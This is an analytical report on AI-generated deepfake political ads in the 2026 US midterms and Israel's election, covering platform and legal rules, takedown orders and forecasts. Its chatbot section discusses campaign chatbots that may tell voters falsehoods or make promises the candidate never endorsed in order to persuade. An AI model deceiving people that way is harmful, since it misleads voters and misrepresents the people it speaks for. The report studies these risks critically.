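By the time the study came out, Senate Republicans had released a deepfake of the Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, saying "every day gets better for us" during a government shutdown. Schumer had said this to a news outlet, but not on camera. According to WBUR's *Inside the current and future use of AI in political ads* (2025), an NRSC spokesperson answered critics by saying AI was "not going anywhere".

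In November 2025, Mike Collins, a Republican running for the Senate in Georgia, used a deepfake of Senator Jon Ossoff saying he had only seen a farm on Instagram, which Ossoff never said. Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* quotes Collins's defense: "Our team is doing it just like the White House."

The White House regularly posts AI-generated images that promote Trump and mock his critics. Isabel Linzer of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Tuquero that this was "a really normalizing force". Her explanation is plausible, because Republican candidates had little reason to expect criticism from their own side for copying the president. But AI tools were also getting better and cheaper, so the norm against using them in campaigns might have weakened anyway.

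Misleading quotation is much older than AI. The Washington Times (2025) describes a 1995 commercial by the labor federation AFL-CIO in which Newt Gingrich, then the House speaker, seemed to say that Medicare would "wither on the vine", though his full remarks referred to the agency that ran it. Some ads in 2026 used AI to mislead in much the same way. James Talarico once said that the southern border should have a giant welcome mat and a lock on the door. Tuquero describes an AI-generated ad by the conservative group Citizens for Sanity in which Talarico rolls out the mat to cheers from armed men, with no mention of the lock.

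Some consultants would accept AI in ads that are obviously jokes. In Campaigns & Elections' *‘A Parody Tool’*, the new creative head of the Republican firm FP1 says AI can work if the campaign is open about it and doesn't try to pass the result off as real. This standard is reasonable, but any sponsor can abuse it by calling an ad a joke once people complain. Three Republican-endorsed men who lost a 2025 school board race near Columbus, Ohio, had released AI-generated clips of their three Democratic-backed opponents saying outrageous things. According to The New York Times' *The age of artificial intelligence political ads is upon us*, people disagreed over whether the clips were dangerous deception or lighthearted fun.

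There was also little social pressure to label ads. The radio reporter Jackson (2026) cites research showing that voters typically don't notice disclaimers. If so, they are unlikely to notice when one is missing.

### Why the parties differed

Democrats were much slower than Republicans to adopt AI in their campaigns, partly because many operatives worried about privacy and their own jobs, according to Axios. It cites an American Association of Political Consultants survey in which 64 percent of Republican consultants and 49 percent of Democratic ones used AI daily. Republicans also sponsored nearly seven times as many AI-generated ads as Democrats. Slower adoption probably explains only part of that gap, because many Democrats were using AI where voters couldn't see it.

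An October Washington Post article, *AI ad mocks Talarico as Bible-defacing radical. Dems bet it will backfire* (Shuham, 2026), gives examples of the less visible work. About 200 campaigns used CampSight, a progressive group's tool that monitors what chatbots tell voters about candidates and suggests how to improve the answers. A Democratic fundraising firm used AI to draft emails as soon as news broke.

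Democrats also had money for technology. Schneier on Security's *AI and the Future of American Politics* reports that the progressive fund Higher Ground Labs has invested $50 million since 2017, while a Republican counterpart, Startup Caucus, has announced only one investment since 2022, of $50,000.

Democrats had stronger reasons than Republicans to keep AI out of their ads. Eric Wilson, a Republican strategist, said in NPR's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* that arguments over AI's environmental footprint and its effect on workers and unions make using it awkward for Democrats. "We just don't have that on the right," Wilson said. Democrats were also running ads that attacked opponents over AI. *In the first "AI election," Democrats launch an ad blitz* (Curi, 2026) reported a $4 million purchase of such ads in key House races five days before the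 vote.

Some Democrats advertised that they didn't use AI. One of Talarico's ads accused Ken Paxton of "selling off Texas" for data centers and carried the notice "Made by humans, not AI." In another, Talarico walked among television sets playing the AI-generated attacks on him and said he didn't need AI because the truth about Paxton was bad enough. Ads like these are one way to enforce a norm against using AI in campaign ads, because they are meant to hurt candidates who break it. Talarico won, but that doesn't show that the tactic worked, just as Michael Lee's defeat doesn't show that "Bonkers Bichler" failed.

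The National Democratic Training Committee, which trains candidates and their staff, also discourages fake videos of opponents in its AI course. More than 1,000 people have taken it.

### Professional codes and platform rules

The consultants' association declared in 2023 that deceptive deepfakes violate its code of ethics. It can discipline its members, but nobody has to be a member to make ads. Voters seem to agree with the association. Shuham cites a poll of 1,568 likely voters by the association's foundation, in which about nine in ten said it was "completely unacceptable" to make an AI video of an opponent saying something they never said, whether or not the video disclosed the use of AI.

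The main platforms set their rules before the 2026 campaign, and these mostly concerned disclosure:

- **Google** began requiring advertisers to disclose realistic synthetic content in election ads in November 2023.
- **Meta** introduced a similar rule for political ads in January 2024.
- **X** started accepting candidates' ads again in 2023 and had a general policy against deceptive synthetic media.
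- **TikTok** banned paid political ads in 2019 and later told users to label realistic AI-generated content.

A disclosure rule still allows a sponsor to show an opponent doing something absurd. The Citizens for Sanity ads about Talarico had about 1.4 million impressions on Facebook by late June. Platform rules also don't apply to broadcast television, where federal law bars stations from censoring a candidate's own ads.

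### What a campaign gains and risks

AI makes staging a scene much cheaper. Adrian Shelley, the Texas director of Public Citizen, told Tuquero that falsehoods like the ones about Talarico would once have required "a full movie studio". Republicans told Axios that AI-generated ads are cheaper and easier to make than traditional commercials.

Lower production costs matter less for ads with a lot of airtime. WMP's October totals average about $650,000 in spending per AI-generated ad. If a conventional ad costs $40,000 to produce and an AI-generated one costs $5,000, AI would cut the total cost of an ad with $650,000 of airtime by only about 5 percent. An AI-generated ad that was 10 percent less persuasive would then be worse value. A candidate who only posts videos online for free would save nearly 90 percent.

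Good AI-generated work may not be quick to make. A week after the vote, the trade magazine Campaigns & Elections published an essay, *AI Didn’t Make Me Faster. It Made Me Better* (Greenwood, 2026), that describes working with AI as "labor intensive – achingly so".

Outrageous ads also attract free attention. The Citizens for Sanity video of Talarico singing in a dress got millions of views, and news articles about such ads describe them to readers who would not otherwise have seen them. FiftyPlusOne speculates that the Spencer Pratt videos were meant less for Los Angeles voters than for online influencers who already liked him. The attention can bring donations and followers, so a candidate may think a video was worthwhile even after losing.

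Voter distrust is probably the most serious danger for a campaign, since the legal risk is so low. Some operatives warned Axios that voters might dismiss the ads as slop or consider their makers dishonest. In September, Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told Axios that Paxton would probably be better off letting Talarico's real quotes speak for themselves. *Human-Made Ads Still Perform Better Than AI Spots, Study Finds* (Greenwood, 2026) reported that consumers were more likely to prefer ads made by people. But preferring an ad is different from being persuaded by it, and a Republican who finds a deepfake unacceptable may still vote for the Republican who ran it.

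The 2026 election results are most likely to change what consultants believe about voters' distrust. If enough Republican consultants conclude that AI-generated ads hurt their candidates, they will make fewer of them, even if the conclusion is wrong. The results don't change what AI costs, and they affect penalties only if the winners pass new laws. Free news coverage of AI-generated ads will probably shrink as the ads become ordinary, whoever won in 2026, though that could push campaigns to make more outrageous ones.

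Strategists have said little in public since the vote about whether they will change how they use AI-generated ads. At Newsweek's post-election event, the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan and the Democratic adviser Andrew Mamo discussed AI as a political issue but not the future of AI-generated ads. Strategists may say more at a Campaigns & Elections conference on the lessons of the election, to be held in Washington on December 8, though firms that sold AI-generated ads in 2026 have a financial reason not to call them a mistake.

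Both parties can also find reasons in the results to keep their current approach to AI-generated ads. Democrats won while mostly avoiding them, so they have little reason to make more. Republicans can blame their defeat on prices and the Iran war rather than on the ads. The gap between the parties in their use of AI ads could therefore last through 2028.

### Chatbots that text voters

Campaigns also began using chatbots to hold text conversations with voters. Wilson told NPR that a person almost always writes and sends the first message, and that the AI takes over if the voter replies. Convos, which sells such chatbots, trains each one on material such as the candidate's website and past remarks, according to Deseret News (2026). Its chief executive, Tom Carroll, says the chatbots answer within 30 seconds in any language. The company worked with ten campaigns in 2025 and had about 50 by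 July 2026, half its target for the year.

Another company, Vector Political, told NPR it had sent 2.5 million texts in 2026 and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations. It also said that 5 to 10 percent of people respond, and that 10 to 20 percent of those exchange ten or more texts. If every text went to a different person, at least 125,000 people would have replied, and 12,500 to 50,000 would have exchanged ten or more texts. The number of replies may be consistent with the number of conversations if Vector doesn't count short replies, such as requests to stop texting.

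Two days after the election, Bayar (2026) warned in a Brennan Center article, *Political Campaigns Are Using Generative AI for Conversations with Voters*, that as campaigns use chatbots more, voters may receive false information or promises that the campaign doesn't endorse. Both can happen when a voter asks about something the candidate has never addressed. For example, if a farmer asks whether the candidate would vote to keep a particular subsidy, the safe answer is that the candidate hasn't taken a position, but a chatbot trying to win the farmer over might say yes.

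AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* describes studies in which chatbots persuaded people mainly by making many factual claims, whether or not the claims were accurate. A campaign that tunes its chatbot only to persuade could therefore end up with one that makes more claims and checks them less. Even if only one reply in 200 contained a falsehood, 25,000 conversations with ten replies each would produce 1,250 such replies. Fact-checkers would see few of them because the messages are private.

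Nathan Rifkin, whose company, Scale to Win, organizes and raises money for progressives, told NPR that the risks outweigh the benefits. He also worried that people could get a chatbot to say horrific things in a candidate's voice. NPR gives no example of either problem from a real campaign.

Norms for chatbots are still unsettled. Josh Justice, who runs a conventional texting company, considers it unethical to use generative AI to communicate with voters, and says a disclaimer helps but defeats the purpose. AI texting companies told NPR that their clients don't like to talk about using the technology, partly because nobody knows how the public will react. That suggests campaigns see some risk to their reputation.

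Even some critics of AI have used it in their campaigns. Ace Parsi, a Democratic House candidate in West Virginia, told CBS News shortly before the vote that he was "personally pretty against AI" and had drafted a proposal to block data centers that lack local support (*Campaign texts, now powered by AI*). His campaign still used chatbots to text voters, which he called probably its most complicated decision.

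### Forecasts

Few people have made predictions specifically about 2028. Of the forecasts below, only Wright's mentions 2028, and the first three were made before the midterms.

| Forecast | Source | Before or after the vote |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI in political ads is here to stay | NRSC spokesperson, in WBUR | Before (October 2025) |
| AI will make campaigns more interactive and personalized | Eric Wilson, in NPR | Before (July 2026) |
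| AI agents will phone voters to persuade them | Republican operative, in Axios | Before (2026) |
| AI-generated ads will return in 2028 and look much better, unless a law stops them | Wright | After (November 4) |
| More campaigns will use chatbots, exposing voters to errors and false promises | Bayar | After (November 5) |

The forecasts are compatible, and most of them predict an extension of something campaigns already do. Phone calls by AI agents would be the biggest change, although a Democratic candidate in Pennsylvania tried a conversational robocaller in 2023. Wilson works to get conservative campaigns to adopt new technology, which is a reason to give his optimism somewhat less weight.

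In 2025, the Republican consultant David Kanevsky told the news site NOTUS that AI wouldn't "show up in ways that voters see in their advertising" in the midterms but would make consultants more efficient behind the scenes. Consultants did use it heavily that way, but voters also saw at least 289 AI-generated ads. Kanevsky seems to have underestimated how quickly campaigns would stop worrying about criticism.

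Trump's influence on the norm could also fade by 2028, because he can't run for president again. Republican candidates may then copy a nominee who uses AI differently.

If the ads improve as much as Wright expects, they will also be harder to count. WMP's coders look for visuals that seem artificial, so its 2028 total could fall even if campaigns use AI more.

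## Israeli and other foreign assessments

Foreign writers covered AI in the US midterms before the vote, but few seem to have assessed it afterwards. Israel is a useful comparison because it held an election on October 27, a week before the American one, under new national rules on AI in campaign material. A judge there ordered candidates to take down misleading or improper AI videos, an order no American official can easily give. But on election day the prime minister shared a fake picture of a polling station, and the post got more than two million views.

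### How much AI Israeli politicians used

There is better evidence that AI saturated the campaign in Israel than in the United States. *Inside the world's first 'AI election'* (Kennedy, 2026), a Channel 4 News article published on the day of the Israeli vote, cites an analysis by researchers at Israel's Open University of more than 50,000 social media posts by politicians and parties. Almost 15 percent of the posts contained what Kennedy calls deepfakes. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu's party, Likud, used AI in just under a third of its posts, more than any other party.

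The Israeli study's figure can't be compared directly with AI's 3 percent share of American ad spending, because it is based on posts rather than dollars. But the study measured unpaid social media material, for which no total exists in the United States.

"Deepfakes" is probably the wrong word for much of it. Nobody would mistake two of Kennedy's examples for real footage. One shows the opposition politician Gadi Eisenkot carrying a baby with the face of Mansour Abbas, who leads the Arab party Ra'am. The other shows Eisenkot as a character in the video game Grand Theft Auto who steals right-wing votes and delivers them to Arab politicians.

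It is unclear whether the AI posts helped the parties that made them. Ifigenia Moutzi, a disinformation researcher, told Kennedy that AI-generated election posts from early October got nearly three times as many likes as other posts. But Einhorn's (2026) article *בחירות ה־AI הראשונות הסתיימו. מה למדנו מהן?* ("The first AI election is over. What did we learn from it?"), published in the Israeli business newspaper Globes on November 2, concluded that the parties that posted the most AI content did not always get the biggest response.

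Both findings can be true. Suppose a large party gets 3,000 likes on every post and uses AI in 30 of its 100 posts, while a small party gets 500 likes on every post and uses AI in five of its 100. The AI posts would average about 2,640 likes and the others about 1,560, even though AI made no difference to how many likes either party got. Likes are also a poor measure of votes, since people mostly like posts from politicians they already support.

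Kennedy cites a survey by the Israel Internet Association in which a quarter of Israelis said they were "considering or intending" to use chatbots to decide how to vote. Because that figure includes people who were only considering it, the share who actually did it was probably smaller. In an American survey quoted by Xinhua, one in five voters planned to use AI to look into a race on their ballot, but only 1 percent considered AI their most credible source of election information. Looking into a race is a more modest use of AI than asking it whom to vote for, so the two surveys don't show which country's voters relied on AI more.

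### The label rules

Israel's parliament, the Knesset, amended its 1959 law on election propaganda before the campaign. According to Israel National News, campaign material created or substantially edited by digital means must now carry a clear notice that it does not show something captured in reality. The requirement expires a year after election day.

Noam Sohlberg, a Supreme Court justice who chairs the Central Elections Committee, issued detailed rules on July 26. The Yeshiva World's *AI ELECTION RULES* reported that the committee stressed that many uses of AI need no label. Content needs a label only if people could mistake it for authentic documentation of a person, place, event, document or object. Kennedy's statement that all AI-generated posts need one is therefore too broad. A cartoon like "Bonkers Bichler" would probably be exempt, as would the baby with Abbas's face.

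*Israel Issues Deepfake Disclosure Rules for Election Campaign Publications* (Ravia and Hammer, 2026) describes the required label. It can be a written statement or one of two standard symbols, one for content made mostly by digital means and the other for real content that someone has materially altered. Audio needs a spoken notice at the beginning and end. In a video, the lettering must be at least 5 percent of the screen's height or width, whichever is greater.

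On an ordinary widescreen video, 1,920 pixels wide and 1,080 high, the label's letters would have to be 96 pixels tall, nearly 9 percent of the picture's height. The Senate Republicans' deepfake of James Talarico, which had "AI-generated" in small type in a corner, would almost certainly not have met this standard.

Some Israelis thought labels would not be enough. A July 31 editorial in the Jerusalem Post, *Israel must enforce its new election rules for the age of AI*, welcomed the rules but called them "only a beginning". It called for a fast complaints process, meaningful penalties, and liability for parties that spread fakes through supposedly independent accounts. It also called for protecting satire, with deception as the dividing line.

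The editorial's main example was a Likud video in which an AI-generated Eisenkot turns away from a figure in an "Israeli unity" shirt and embraces Abbas. Critics said the figure resembled Eisenkot's son Gal, who was killed in Gaza in December 2023. Likud denied intending the resemblance but released a new version with a woman in place of the figure. Public anger seems to have led Likud to change the video but not to withdraw it.

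Labels on party videos do little about fake accounts. Ynet, an Israeli news site, reported on July 27 that the Knesset's research center considered Israel unprepared for elections in the age of AI, partly because AI makes it easy to create thousands of fake profiles. The Israel Democracy Institute, a research organization in Jerusalem, complained that the law, one section of which still forbids using curses and amulets to influence voters, had never defined election interference for the digital age.

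### Two takedown orders

On the day he issued the label rules, Sohlberg also ordered Finance Minister Bezalel Smotrich and his party to delete an AI-generated video from all their social media accounts. The video showed a figure resembling Eisenkot shaking hands with Mahmoud Abbas, the head of the Palestinian Authority, before Mansour Abbas joined them. According to Israel National News' *Precedential ruling against AI election ads* (2026), a caption said that AI had been used to edit the video. Sohlberg ruled that the caption was insufficient because the way Facebook displays videos makes viewers unlikely to notice it consistently.

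The second order went against Eisenkot. On July 10, his party released a video in which he walks among AI-generated soldiers, some of them fighting and others knocking on a family's door, as if to report a death. Likud petitioned for an injunction, according to the text of Sohlberg's decision (2026). The Russian-language news site IsraelInfo reported on August 6 that Sohlberg had ordered Eisenkot to remove the video and pay costs. Sohlberg based the order on the use of the army uniform rather than on deception. He considered the uniform an "intangible public resource", which candidates may not use in their campaigns.

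Sohlberg acted against Smotrich under a ban on unfair interference in an opponent's campaign, and against Eisenkot under the ban on using public resources. Neither order depended on the new label requirement, so they give some support to Powers Gardner and Cleland's argument that the law should punish the conduct instead of the technology. But "unfair interference" is much vaguer than the specific lies they want to prohibit, and an American judge would probably find it too broad for a law on political speech.

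The orders at least went against both sides, since Smotrich belonged to Netanyahu's government and Eisenkot was trying to replace it. That matters because one person decides which campaign videos are too misleading to stay online.

### The fake polling station

The rules did not prevent the most widely seen fake of election day, a picture that appeared to show a crowd of voters in the town of Sakhnin. A study by FakeReporter, an Israeli group that tracks disinformation, found that the picture was AI-generated, Ynet reported on October 28. Netanyahu had shared it along with a television channel's report of unusual crowding at polling stations in Arab communities. He also urged right-wing supporters to vote because turnout was high in Arab areas.

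The post got more than two million views, about two-thirds of the roughly three million that FakeReporter counted for all the misleading material in its study. Most of the other examples Ynet describes didn't need AI. An anonymous Telegram channel claimed that Ra'am officials had driven a truck full of cash to hand out to voters. Netanyahu shared another report alleging that someone was spoiling right-wing parties' slips, with a photo of a crumpled ballot slip. The elections committee found no evidence of systematic damage.

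American researchers had feared this kind of AI-generated image, but the best-documented US hoaxes of November 3 relied mostly on old photographs and misread data. In Israel, Netanyahu shared the fake while running for prime minister, which gave it an audience that an anonymous account would rarely reach. A labeling rule probably would not have helped, because he was passing on a news channel's picture and may not have known it was fake. Voting would also have ended long before a normal complaint was resolved.

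Sharon Haleva-Amir, a communications professor at Reichman University, told Kennedy that "we can never be sure anymore" whether AI has distorted an election. Her doubt is reasonable for an election as a whole, but too pessimistic about individual fakes. FakeReporter exposed the Sakhnin picture within a day, and researchers could test in an experiment whether such pictures make people more likely to vote. But neither the exposure nor an experiment would show how many Israelis voted because of Netanyahu's post.

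### Israel's rules and the American ones

| | Israel | United States |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who decides | The judge who chairs the national elections committee | State regulators, prosecutors and courts, under laws that differ by state |
| How fast | Within about four weeks of the video's release in Eisenkot's case | Months for the complaints about satirical mailers in Montana |
| What a label achieves | Did not save Smotrich's video | Took a parody of Kamala Harris outside Minnesota's ban |
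| Penalty | Removal and legal costs in the two AI cases | From small fines to prison on paper, but apparently no reported fine or conviction under a state deepfake law in 2026 |

Israel's main advantage is that a single official can order a video removed nationwide. In New York, Democrats complained to the state elections board in August about Bruce Blakeman's unlabelled AI ads, including a 43-second video of AI versions of Governor Kathy Hochul and Mayor Zohran Mamdani strolling through a park. On September 25, *AI ads are popular in the 2026 midterms* (Goldin, 2026) still described the violation as an allegation.

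Even four weeks is slow for a campaign video, which gets most of its views in the first few days. The Jerusalem Post's editorial warned that a ruling issued weeks late is meaningless. An American state would also struggle to copy the Israeli system, because US courts are suspicious of orders that block political speech in advance. Judge Stras raised this objection, among others, to Minnesota's law on lies about voting.

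Israeli penalties were small. According to IsraelInfo, Sohlberg upheld five of six complaints about Netanyahu's campaign videos and ordered him to pay 29,000 shekels (roughly $10,000) in costs. The Jerusalem Post's *Sohlberg, CEC rule Itamar Ben-Gvir prison video election propaganda* reports a 20,000-shekel order against another party leader. Neither case was about AI, but both suggest that a party could treat such orders as a minor campaign expense.

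The European Union allows much larger penalties, with fines of up to 15 million euros. In Finland, Demokraatti's *EU sääntelee jatkossa myös poliitikkojen tuottamaa tekoälysisältöä* (2026) reports that EU transparency duties for AI content took effect on August 2 and cover what politicians post on social media in their professional role. Jenni Koskinen, a director at the Finnish agency that enforces the rules, said the agency would first aim to advise people and let them correct mistakes. That approach is more lenient toward politicians who forget a label, but it probably won't stop a fake released the night before a vote.

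### What foreign writers said about the American vote

No Israeli retrospective on AI in the American campaign seems to have appeared in the month after November 3. The Jerusalem Post's *US midterm results reveal how Israeli leaders must shift*, an opinion article from November 5, attributes the result to rising costs, political distrust and fatigue with the Iran war. It then discusses Israel's alliance with the United States and does not mention AI. Israeli writers who follow the technology had their own country's election to analyze, which is the subject of Einhorn's article.

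Commentary from other countries also seems to have concentrated on Trump and foreign policy. Watching America, a site that collects foreign views of the United States, lists articles on the midterms from Ireland, India, Nigeria and Uganda on its page *US Election Results Send One Clear Message to Israeli Politics* (2026). None of their headlines is about AI, but the selection is too small to rule out assessments of AI's role elsewhere.

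Foreign outlets had shown more interest before the vote. eNCA's *AI ad blitz distorts US midterms* (2026), a French news agency article on a South African broadcaster's site, began by describing a realistic video of Abdul El-Sayed, a Senate candidate in Michigan, laughing at a card that read "Death to America". The headline implies that the ads had an effect, which nobody had measured. El-Sayed won, though he might have won by more without the ad.

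Dale Leal's October 24 article in Spain's El País was more cautious than accounts of an AI blitz, and has proved more accurate. It said spending on AI-generated ads was tiny compared with the more than $10 billion that campaigns and outside groups had spent on advertising, and described the effect on voters as "yet to be seen".

State-backed media in China and Russia had reasons to emphasize the damage. Xinhua covered deceptive ads together with the AI industry's lobbying against regulation, and quoted American critics who doubted that voters could still make informed choices. Many of its facts came from respectable American sources, but its choice of facts suited a government that benefits when American democracy looks dysfunctional. Izvestia, whose website discloses financial support from Russia's digital ministry, headlined its October article "Shame and falsehood" and presented deepfakes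 as a new Republican weapon.

The most careful foreign analysis came from the Israeli science site Hayadan on October 14. It separates four things that writers often confuse: what AI can do, documented use of it, coordinated distribution, and a proven effect on how people vote. It points out that the 164 AI-generated ads WMP had found by September included routine uses of AI, such as backgrounds and animation, as well as deepfakes, and that the count did not measure persuasion.
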